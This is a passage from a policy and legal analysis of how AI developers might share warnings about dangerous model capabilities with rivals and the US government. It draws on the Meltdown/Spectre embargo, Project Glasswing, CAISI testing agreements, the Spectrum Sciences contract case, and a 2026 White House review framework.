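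None of the seven companies had told US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, or CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works closely with it. Both found out from the public announcement. The White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency hadn't known either. IBM, which was not one of the seven, seems to have contacted the government beforehand. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) quotes Senator John Thune telling a July 2018 hearing that IBM was the only company that had reported doing so.

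Several Chinese companies knew about the flaws before the public did. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Fox Business, names the computer maker Lenovo. It also names the cloud provider Alibaba, citing a person familiar with the company. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reports that Thune's committee confirmed Huawei had also known before the public.

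Lenovo said an NDA protected Intel's information. The NDA could bind Lenovo but couldn't stop a government from reading Lenovo's email. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew about the flaws, because the authorities there routinely monitor such conversations. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared anything with the Chinese government "speculative and baseless", and security researchers had no evidence of misuse. That is only mildly reassuring, since Arm told the Senate it had no way to detect whether anyone had exploited the flaws.

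Intel said it had meant to brief governments before January 9 but ran out of time. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018), who led the analysis of such flaws at CERT/CC, gave the hearing deeper reasons why companies are reluctant to tell governments. A government is both a customer and a regulator, and a company that tells one government must explain why it didn't tell the others. The company also has to trust the government to use the information only for defence. An intelligence agency might prefer to exploit a flaw while it still works, misusing the information without leaking it.

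Giving governments a few days' notice wouldn't have helped much. Microsoft had a programme that warned approved governments five days before publication, but Meltdown and Spectre became public six days early, before that warning would have been due. Arm changed its practice after talking to Congress, and briefed the Department of Homeland Security before the next variant became public in 2018.

### What the silence cost, and a substitute for the NDA

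Manion judged the whole effort "reasonably successful", because competitors had cooperated and the largest service providers had protected many users at once. He also thought the companies had tried too hard to prevent an early leak. One hurried Windows update let any user of an affected computer take complete control of it, and another stopped some AMD machines from starting.

The firms that knew about the flaws early gained a commercial advantage without breaking any promise. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could say almost immediately that their cloud customers were largely safe. The technology chief of Joyent, a smaller cloud company, said it was "scrambling" and complained that others had had a six-month head start. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on January 19. An arrangement that warns only a few leading AI developers could put smaller ones at the same disadvantage.

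Linux's developers then designed a replacement for the NDA. Their hardware security team isn't a legal body, so it can't sign a contract. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* instead sets out a memorandum that each developer agrees to follow. The company reporting a flaw lists everyone else who knows, so that the experts can talk to each other. They work on an encrypted mailing list. Anyone who breaks the rules loses access to that case and all future ones, which the developers call "a highly effective deterrent in our community".

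That seems plausible, because exclusion takes effect immediately, needs no proof of damages, and hurts an engineer whose standing depends on working on such problems. But exclusion can punish a leak only if someone traces it to its source. By August 2018, Kroah-Hartman said that Intel had "gotten better" and that Linux developers had received proper notice of the latest flaw.

### Would an embargo hold for an AI capability?

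Everyone in the 2017 group knew that the secrecy would end on January 9. A fixed date makes a promise easier to keep, and the companies could set one because they expected to have fixes ready by then. A dangerous AI capability may have no such fix. If A's model can break into networks, software makers can fix each flaw it finds, but the model will still be able to search for more. If the model can help people make biological weapons, the defences might include new vaccines, which can take years to develop.

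The secret may lose its value when other developers' models catch up, and A doesn't control when that happens. GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model on AISI's practice network in less than seven months, about as long as the Meltdown embargo lasted. A and B could agree to review every two months whether to keep the secret, which would be better than a contract that expires on an arbitrary date.

The chip makers also needed each other's silence. Intel, AMD and Arm all had customers at risk from Spectre, and none could protect them without help from the companies that write operating systems. But AMD's processors weren't vulnerable to Meltdown, and AMD had good reason to say so before Linux slowed them down with a fix they didn't need. Its engineer probably didn't intend to reveal anything, but one of the best clues came from the company with the least to repair. In AI, B shares A's problem if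 B's own next model will have the same ability. If B is a year behind, it has little to fix but could still learn a lot from A.

Larger groups are also more likely to leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in any month. The chance that *n* organisations keep it for *t* months is then 0.995^(*nt*). Ten organisations would have a 70% chance of keeping it for seven months. Two hundred would have about one chance in a thousand, and their chance would fall to 70% after about eleven days. This fits Manion's advice that wider disclosures need shorter embargoes. Few companies build the most capable models, which helps A if it only wants to warn rivals, but much less if it wants to warn every hospital and power company that the model could attack.

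The biggest difference from AI is what a recipient could do with the secret. AMD's main commercial benefit from knowing about Spectre was time to prepare, and it didn't learn how to build a faster processor. One AI developer's elicitation method, however, could directly improve a rival's products. The seven months of silence are therefore decent evidence that rivals can avoid leaks when they all want a repair, but poor evidence that they would resist misusing something valuable, because the chip makers faced little temptation.

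An embargo suits the software flaws that an AI model finds, since these can be repaired like any others. It would also suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. It suits a warning that a model has a dangerous capability much less well, since there is no repair to wait for, unless the participants can find some other defence and agree when it is ready.

### Two proposals to adapt the practice to AI

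*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which developers and independent researchers who find a dangerous capability report it to a coordinator inside the US government. Some reports would be voluntary and others compulsory. The coordinator would sort them and pass the important ones to "defenders", who include private companies and the government agencies responsible for particular risks. The purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

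They argue that defenders can do useful things without a patch. A government can test how serious the danger is and strengthen likely targets, and companies that rent out computing power can tighten security. In one of their examples, a developer finds a hacking ability in an unreleased model, and the government and AI companies use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

The plan reverses the order of disclosure in 2017, when the companies meant to tell the government last. It would have avoided surprising the senators, but it doesn't remove Manion's worry about what a government might do with the information. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that there are several disincentives to reporting to the government.

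*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) pays more attention to commercial secrets. Developers would report dangerous capabilities, test results, accidents and safeguards to government bodies, other developers and independent experts. Only the government would receive details of how developers train and use their models. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any, which gives it a reason to join. The next table applies these rules to A's finding about its hacking model.

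| Layer of A's finding | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| Existence of the capability | Government, contributing developers and independent experts |
| Strength | The same three groups |
| Elicitation method | Probably the same three groups |
| Origin in training | Government only |

The elicitation method is hard to classify because Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers document safety tests with their "underlying code and data", which for a hacking test could include the prompts and tools A most wants to protect. Yet B wouldn't learn that the ability had appeared without special training, even though A could safely share that. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. For example, a technique for controlling a model can be both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

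Both proposals built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Parts of both proposals have since reappeared separately. The FMF's agreement lets developers warn one another but doesn't require members to contribute information before they can receive it. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse connected with the White House's 2026 review framework, takes up the idea of a central coordinator.

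### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners in this effort, *Project Glasswing*, were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop competing models, though Google and Amazon are also major investors in Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta were not launch partners.

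Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). The use of credits suggests that partners accessed Mythos Preview as a service on Anthropic's terms and didn't receive a copy. If so, Anthropic could cut off a partner that misused the model, as it had cut off OpenAI's commercial access the year before. But its competitors could still learn a great deal about the model's strength by using it, and they could do so before ordinary customers. In their 2025 cross-tests, Anthropic and OpenAI had examined only each other's released models.

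Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* mentions two early results: a flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and another in the video program FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. Manion cites a count of just over 20,000 flaws of every severity disclosed worldwide in all of 2017. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because companies often repair their own code without announcing each flaw. Even so, the partners had created a great deal of repair work in about two months.

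Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its conditions. It had already announced what the model could do. The partners mostly scanned their own code, so each dangerous detail could stay with the few people who had to repair it, and each flaw could have its own short embargo. This was a clever way to avoid depending on a single secret, which would be unlikely to survive for long among 200 organisations. The number of flaws found measures how much defenders used the model, and is no evidence either way on whether a partner or its suppliers let unauthorised people use it.

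Glasswing also avoided two mistakes made in 2017. It included the Linux Foundation from the start, and Anthropic worked with the US government before expanding the project. The arrangement closely resembles the worked example that O'Brien and colleagues imagined two years earlier, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself.

Anthropic also decided how long their head start would last. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic said models of the same class would reach all its customers within weeks. It had announced plans to sell shares to the public one day earlier. Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities would soon spread anyway, so waiting much longer might have achieved little. But a developer with a product to sell has its own reasons to end the wait, whereas Google set the 2017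 date after asking the chip makers how long their repairs would take. The 150 new organisations had only a few weeks to search their software before Anthropic planned to offer similar models to everyone else.

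## Giving models and test results to a US laboratory by contract

The chip makers did not tell the US government about Meltdown and Spectre, so it learned of them from the news. At least five leading AI developers have since agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It signed these agreements before its name changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

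A government doesn't sell a competing model, so it looks like a safer recipient than a rival. But it buys AI from several competing companies, its intelligence agencies might value a new method of attack, and it is harder to sue.

### What developers give CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST described each as a memorandum of understanding. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

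By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. Testers need these versions, but they are also the ones a thief would want.

NIST hasn't said whether CAISI receives copies of the models or connects to the developers' own servers. A developer can cut off a connection, as Anthropic did to OpenAI, but it can't take back a copy. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so those tests may well require a copy.

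Like any outside tester, CAISI might underestimate a model's capabilities unless developer A shares how it elicited them. Nothing NIST has published suggests that developers explain what in their training produced a capability.

The developers get free expert testing in return. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI, together with the UK's AI Security Institute, found security problems in both companies' systems. The companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made.

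A developer that signs with a measurement laboratory may also be disclosing information to other parts of the government. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, regularly gives feedback. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies among the bodies the office works with on evaluations. Manion's worry about what a government might do with news of the chip flaws also applies here.

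Neither CAISI nor the developers have published the contracts. On May 11, Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the Commerce Department's link to the May announcement led to an error page, and later to CAISI's home page. The reason was unclear, and the department didn't immediately comment. NIST's website carries the announcement, and nothing indicates that the agreements had changed.

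### The nearest public contract

In 2023 NIST published a template contract for members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of organisations that work with it on ways to measure AI systems. The contract is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which US law lets federal laboratories use to work with companies. The template excludes national-security testing, so CAISI does not use it to test unreleased models.

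The template is also out of date. NIST renamed and broadened the consortium in May 2026 and sent amendments to existing members, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. Still, the 2023 text shows what the agency was willing to promise AI companies, and the CAISI contracts might contain similar terms.

NIST promised only to use its "best efforts" to keep members' information confidential. If A's file leaked despite sensible precautions by NIST, A might have no claim. NIST's ordinary template for a CRADA with one company uses the same phrase (NIST, 2018), so the promise to the consortium wasn't unusually weak.

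Members also had to mark information as proprietary. Convolve lost much of its case against Seagate over a similar formality. The promise of confidentiality did not apply where the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, required disclosure. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but A can't decide for itself whether the exemption applies.

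Under the template, NIST wasn't liable if its contractors disclosed a member's information. This could matter at CAISI, which is small and may have to rely on contractors. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If CAISI needs outside specialists to run a biology test, A should ask who they are and get a separate NDA from each.

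Consortium members that wanted to exchange secrets with each other had to sign separate NDAs, so two competitors could both belong without owing each other any duty of confidence. A government agreement of this kind therefore doesn't replace the Frontier Model Forum's agreement among rivals.

Two more terms in NIST's 2018 template would affect a warning. NIST may use the company's information only for the purposes in an attached research plan, and it needs the company's written consent to pass the information to anyone else, unless the law requires disclosure. These terms suit a company that wants to protect a product, but if the CAISI contracts contain them, CAISI can't tell B what it found in A's model unless A agrees.

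CAISI might not even be allowed to try A's prompts on B's model, although this could be the quickest way to find out whether B's model has the same capability. B could read any prompts that CAISI ran on B's servers. A could agree in advance to let CAISI pass on an anonymous warning, but it would have to think of this while negotiating, probably months before it had anything to warn about.

The consortium's amended CRADA also restricts what members may say. A member may describe its participation only in a statement that NIST has approved, and must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Those rules concern publicity about the consortium, but a developer negotiating a testing agreement should still make sure it remains free to publish warnings about its own model.

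### What binds the officials

The CRADA statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, bars a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it got from its partner under a CRADA, and sets no end date for this duty. The agency may protect results that the government itself produces, but only for up to five years.

A's prompts should therefore have lasting protection. CAISI's own finding that A's model took over a network in 7 of 10 attempts might be protected for only five years, and only if the agency chose to protect it. Five years is long enough for most commercial secrets in AI but might be too short for a method of making a weapon, although other laws, including those on classified information, could then apply. NIST's May announcement doesn't call the testing agreements CRADAs, so it is unclear whether this statute covers them.

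The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, whatever type of agreement is in place. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official must lose their job. The Act applies even to officials who have never signed an NDA, including anyone at another agency who receives A's file through CAISI.

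But only federal prosecutors can bring charges, and they very rarely do. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979, in a case brought by the car maker Chrysler, that a company can't sue under the Act. A company can, however, ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. That helps A if it hears about the release beforehand, but not if someone has already leaked the file.

The Act also has gaps that matter for AI testing. It generally doesn't cover outside contractors, and it punishes disclosure rather than use. If an official at another agency used A's bug-finding method in that agency's own work without disclosing it, the Act probably wouldn't help A.

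If the government misused A's secrets, A would have to rely mainly on its contract, because the federal trade secret statute that companies use against each other exempts otherwise lawful government activity. A company can sue the United States for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides without a jury. The court can award money but generally can't order an agency to stop using a secret.

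A would also have to show that its contract binds the government. Only an official with contracting authority can bind the government, so an NDA signed by a CAISI scientist might be unenforceable. It is also unclear whether the 2024 agreements are binding, because they were labeled "memoranda of understanding", and while some memoranda create enforceable duties, others only record what the parties intend. The renegotiated versions may have settled this.

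### Spectrum Sciences v. United States

Spectrum Sciences and Software was a Florida company that supplied the US Air Force with equipment for assembling bombs. It made a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the Air Force, and the Air Force gave Spectrum's secrets to Spectrum's competitors. Judge Allegra (2008) set out the facts at length in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States*.

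The Air Force used a conveyor from the 1970s that could assemble one 500-pound bomb a minute. Guided bombs weighed at least 2,800 pounds once assembled, and the conveyor's lifting frame could hold only 4,000 pounds, so it sometimes had to handle them one at a time. In 2000 Spectrum began paying for improvements itself, hoping to become the main supplier of a better conveyor. It hired the engineer who had developed the system, and he worked out that the existing frame could carry 6,000 pounds if Spectrum changed one beam. Spectrum's chief operating officer testified that nobody, including the Air Force, had known this.

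Spectrum needed the Air Force's help with testing, and the two signed a CRADA in October 2000. The agreement let the Air Force show Spectrum's secrets only to employees and contractors who needed them for the project. An appendix listed the improvements Spectrum had already made. This was sensible because the government also received a licence to use, for its own purposes, whatever Spectrum developed during the project, and to share it in confidence. An AI developer would benefit from making a similar list of its prompts and tools before joint testing begins.

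Spectrum was far more careful than Convolve or nClosures. It put proprietary labels on all but a few of its drawings and stencilled its name on the prototypes in bright orange paint.

In late 2002 the Air Force decided to hold a competition for the new conveyor. It assigned several people who had worked on the CRADA to run it, although others with similar skills were available. On December 31 the CRADA's project manager asked Spectrum for pictures without mentioning that they were for a briefing about the competition. Spectrum sent the Air Force a proposal in February 2003. The officer in charge ordered her staff not to open it, but they opened it and passed it around.

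The engineer who wrote the specifications had never worked on such a system. His supervisor told him not to look at anything Spectrum had produced, but he went to briefings about Spectrum's improvements and repeatedly consulted people who knew its work. He concluded that the conveyor didn't need a radical redesign, without doing any tests or calculations to check that his specifications would work.

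On April 11 the Air Force sent a draft of its requirements to outside companies, including Spectrum's competitors. The draft repeated that conclusion and described several of Spectrum's improvements without crediting the company. After Spectrum complained, the Air Force removed some of the details from the final version, but the competitors had already read the draft. Six companies made offers, and D&D Machinery won the contract.

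The competitors may have benefited most from learning that the old design could be made to work. They could then skip the search for a new one, even without Spectrum's drawings.

The Air Force also tried something like the clean team that Phillips 66 decided not to pay for. It failed because the engineer worked every day with people who knew the secrets, and one instruction from his supervisor wasn't enough to keep him away from the secrets. If the contract had promised only "best efforts", the government could at least have cited that instruction in its defence.

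### How the court decided, and what Spectrum received

Spectrum sued in August 2004. The government disputed what counted as protected information, relying on a website to show that some of it was generally available, which the judge considered inappropriate. It also raised a reverse-engineering defence too late. In 2008 Judge Allegra held that the Air Force had repeatedly broken the agreement by letting its own staff use Spectrum's secrets to write the specifications and then passing secrets to outside companies. He thought some breaches might have been innocent, while others were "fully calculated to take advantage of Spectrum".

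A second trial in 2010 dealt only with damages. The government treated the claim as one for lost profits and wanted to argue that Spectrum wouldn't have won the contract anyway. The judge excluded that evidence because the government had raised the argument too late. He added in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States* (Allegra, 2011) that the government had misunderstood the claim. Spectrum was asking for the value of an asset it had lost, which didn't depend on whether it would have won the contract.

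The court therefore asked what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller for the information at the time of the breach. *Court of Federal Claims details how to compute damages for misappropriation* (2011) explains that the calculation starts with the number of conveyors the Air Force then expected to buy. The court multiplied this by Spectrum's price and a reasonable profit margin, then discounted the result for the risk that the profits wouldn't materialize. The two sides' experts made different assumptions.

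| | Spectrum's expert | Government's expert | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyors sold, 2004–2012 | 162 | 71 | 162 |
| Profit margin | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Yearly discount rate | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| Value of the information | $1,721,373 | $477,008 | $1,211,754 |

The government's expert counted the conveyors that the Air Force had actually ordered. The judge preferred the Air Force's estimates from the time of the breach, because a buyer in 2003 would have relied on them. He chose the lower profit margin because Spectrum had no records to support 20%. He also raised the discount rate slightly, because he thought selling information was closer to the research business than to manufacturing.

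Spectrum won its $1.2 million about six and a half years after it sued. The court had valued the information as of January 1, 2003, and a company that wins a contract case against the US government doesn't normally receive interest for the years before the judgment. At 4.8% a year, the risk-free rate that Spectrum's expert used, $1.2 million in early 2011 was equivalent to about $830,000 in 2003. Spectrum also had to pay for two trials.

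### How far the case helps an AI developer

The case shows that a company can sue the US government in a US court and win, even over military equipment. Judge Allegra quoted an 1860 report in which Congress accepted that the government should answer for its contracts as a private party would. Lawyers elsewhere in the government noticed the case, and the Department of Energy's slides about it, *Spectrum Sciences & Software, Inc. v. United States*, describe the facts in some detail.

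But the government paid nothing extra for deliberate misuse, because contract damages against the United States only compensate for a loss. Propel, by contrast, received an extra sum because the misuse was wilful. The money also usually comes from a general Treasury fund, so the officials who misused the information don't pay, and their agency's budget may not suffer either. Under the deterrence formula used for rival developers, the judgment therefore hardly deters those officials.

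A company can also prove a breach and get no damages. In *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA*, Firestone (2013) ruled that the government had broken its duty of good faith under a CRADA and a licence. The company showed that its losses were foreseeable, but the government showed that they would have happened even without the breach, so the company recovered only its costs.

The way the court valued Spectrum's information would help A after a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer would have expected A's elicitation method to earn $40 million a year for two years before other developers caught up. At a discount rate of 17%, the method would have been worth about $63 million at the time of the breach. If CAISI leaked it to every competitor, A could claim close to that sum without proving which customers it had lost.

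If an agency only used the method internally, A would still own a secret its competitors didn't know, and might have lost little more than the fee it could have charged the agency. Spectrum got its money because the misuse ended in a leak.

Spectrum also knew what had happened because the Air Force sent it the document containing its secrets. A government that buys AI from several developers could repeat this mistake. The Defense Department might learn from a test that A's tools triple a model's success at finding software flaws, and then require every supplier to provide tools that work the same way. A would see that requirement if it wanted to compete, but it probably wouldn't find out if an intelligence agency used the same tools on a classified network.

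A might then be unable to sue even if someone told it about a breach, because the government can refuse to produce evidence that would reveal state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides of a contract dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft where they had stood before the lawsuit, because state secrets kept the courts from fully trying the case. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, which makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model but could also make a breach harder to prove.

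Changes inside the government raise a more immediate question about who may see A's results. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

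An official who moves takes what they remember about unreleased models with them. In Spectrum's case, the Air Force broke its contract partly by giving secrets to its own officials who didn't need them for the project. Whether A could make the same complaint about the White House depends on whom its agreement allows CAISI to inform. The White House also negotiates voluntary safety commitments with these companies, so it could use knowledge of which one was ahead for purposes that have little to do with testing.

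CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Not publishing reduces the risk that CAISI will reveal a developer's secrets, but it also makes the developer's rivals less likely to hear about dangers CAISI has found.

A's most practical remedy is to stop supplying models, which it can do at once because the agreements are voluntary. This threat should matter to CAISI, which can't do its job without the developers' cooperation. But A would be refusing a government that may also be its customer, and the next agency to test its models might have legal powers that CAISI lacks. Refusing would also leave the government less prepared for whatever A's next model can do.

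## The 2026 White House review framework and the fight over its secrecy

CAISI tests models under contracts that it negotiates with each developer. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second way for developers to share information with the government. This process also involves the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the administration has refused to publish its rules. A developer that uses it to warn the government has to rely on confidentiality terms that few people have read.

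### What the order offers developers

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks. Under Section 3(a), they had to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. Under Section 3(b), they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a new model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

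The government can have access for up to 30 days, before the developer releases the model to those other partners. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous capability before almost anyone else outside the company.

Section 3(b)(ii) makes this access subject to suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks and intellectual property protection, as well as "use, and nondisclosure requirements". Much like an NDA, the use and nondisclosure requirements would cover both misuse and leaks. But the order doesn't spell out any of these rules or set a penalty for an official who breaks one.

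Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. Presidents put this clause in most executive orders. Here it means that if an official passed developer A's file to a competitor, A couldn't sue under section 3(b)(ii). To sue for money as Spectrum did, A would need a separate agreement signed by someone with authority to bind the government.

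The use requirements matter most for the NSA, which defends government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. A's elicitation method could help with both jobs, and A would probably not find out if the agency used it to break into foreign networks.

### What attendees revealed about the framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official declined to describe the framework's contents, saying "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

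The next day, the White House showed the document to company staff. Fortune (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Nobody could scan or photograph it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

Those precautions kept the contents secret for less than a day. On August 4, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from several people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks" but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the government would limit which employees could use a model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

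The leaked details concern the government's rules, and none of them came from a developer's model or test results. Still, the leak shows the limits of document controls. A ban on photographs makes it harder to leak seven pages word for word, but an attendee can describe the important parts in a phone call. Developer A's finding that its model can take over a company network is even easier to pass on.

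The reported safeguards also protect the model better than they protect what officials learn from it. Logs would help A find out who had opened the model, but not whether one of those people later told a colleague in procurement which company was ahead. And if the government stores models in its own environment, it presumably holds copies that A can't switch off.

The ban on copying also makes enforcement harder, because a company that remembers a term only from a meeting would struggle to prove that the government broke it. The company might have better written evidence, since Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the government reviews models under "agreed-upon security terms". Those terms could amount to a contract with each developer, but neither side has published one.

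Insiders told Axios that they still didn't know who in the government would see their models or how to start the process. One said officials had more or less defined a frontier model by telling companies, "you know what I mean". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a developer might have to choose between the White House's review and a test by Britain's AISI.

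### Ninety minutes to shut down two models

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models. On June 12, ten days after the president signed the framework, the administration used a different power when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

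Anthropic suspended both models worldwide within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for the framework. BIS had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably could not separate foreign users from American ones in ninety minutes.

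Anthropic replied that other models on the market already had the demonstrated capability and that defenders used it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners, which it hasn't named, then lifted the export controls on June 30. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote in his letter ending the restrictions that the company had promised to search for security risks, work with officials on its future models and tell them about malicious activity. Access to Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations.

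There is no public evidence that BIS acted on anything Anthropic had disclosed in confidence. But BIS belongs to the same department as CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models by agreement. Suppose A tells CAISI that its model can break into networks, CAISI tells BIS, and BIS orders A to cut off its foreign customers. This would not breach a contract that only banned disclosure outside the government.

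A strict permitted-use clause might forbid CAISI to tell BIS, but it would give A little protection against the order itself. US courts don't read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power unless it says so unmistakably. The government also generally owes no contract damages for "public and general" acts, such as a new law that happens to make a contract harder to perform. An order aimed at one company isn't very general, so A might have an argument for damages, but it would lose its customers within hours and still be arguing about the money years later.

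The public may be better off if A doesn't have this protection, since the purpose of warning a government is to let it act. If A discovered that a model it was already selling could help someone make a biological weapon, and refused to withdraw it, officials who felt bound by an NDA to do nothing would be failing at their job. The June directive was a problem because no developer could have predicted it from published criteria. After that, a lawyer may advise A to report less, or to wait until it has prepared its answer.

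The directive also weakens A's most practical remedy against CAISI, the threat to stop cooperating. One of Axios' sources said companies join the framework to stay in the government's "good graces". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June essay from the think tank FAI, argued that the order had really created a compulsory approval system. It pointed to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which apparently went to only a small set of US companies at the government's request. A developer that saw both cases might doubt that it could safely refuse to take part.

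### GOLD EAGLE and the law behind it

Section 2(d) of the order directed the Treasury, working with the NSA and other agencies, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. It coordinates the search for flaws so that companies don't duplicate each other's work, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to repair first and helps distribute the repairs. According to the press release that Protect Democracy quotes, it had already started taking in reports of flaws from several industries. The White House didn't say which companies had joined or on what terms.

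A could use GOLD EAGLE to report the individual, fixable flaws its model finds. Project Glasswing does much the same work, but the government coordinates GOLD EAGLE. It is unclear whether GOLD EAGLE would also accept a warning that the model itself is dangerous. Protect Democracy complained that outsiders couldn't even tell whether it covers incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Companies that share flaws with the government get legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the same statute that exempts some exchanges between competitors from antitrust law. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of security flaws and of ways to exploit them, and "defensive measures". A company that shares these as the Act prescribes has four further protections:

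- Nobody can sue it for sharing them.
- It keeps any trade-secret protection it had.
- Agencies must withhold the information from people who request federal records.
- The government may use the information only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes.

The Act also generally bars federal and state agencies from using what a company shares to regulate that company's lawful activities, except to develop cybersecurity rules. An ordinary NDA could hardly secure this protection, which is close to what a developer worried about BIS would ask for. But like the Act's antitrust exemption, the protection suits a report about one software flaw much better than a warning that A's own model is dangerous.

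The protection has also been unreliable, because the Act expires unless Congress extends it. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then extended it twice, the second time to September 30, 2026. When the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a senior official conceded that without another extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

On August 8 the Senate passed a spending bill that would extend the Act to December 11. The House had passed its own bill without an extension. If the Senate's version prevailed, the Act is in force in early December but expires within days. If the House's version prevailed and Congress passed no other extension, the Act lapsed again on September 30. The government cited the Act in a letter of October 30, but that doesn't show the Act was still in force, because information shared before it expires stays protected afterward. Warnings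 sent after a lapse would not be protected, so A should check whether the Act is in force before sending one.

### Protect Democracy's request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) can be used to test whether the government can keep developers' information secret. On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies involved in each, and the legal authority for both. The group later told the court that it was not seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

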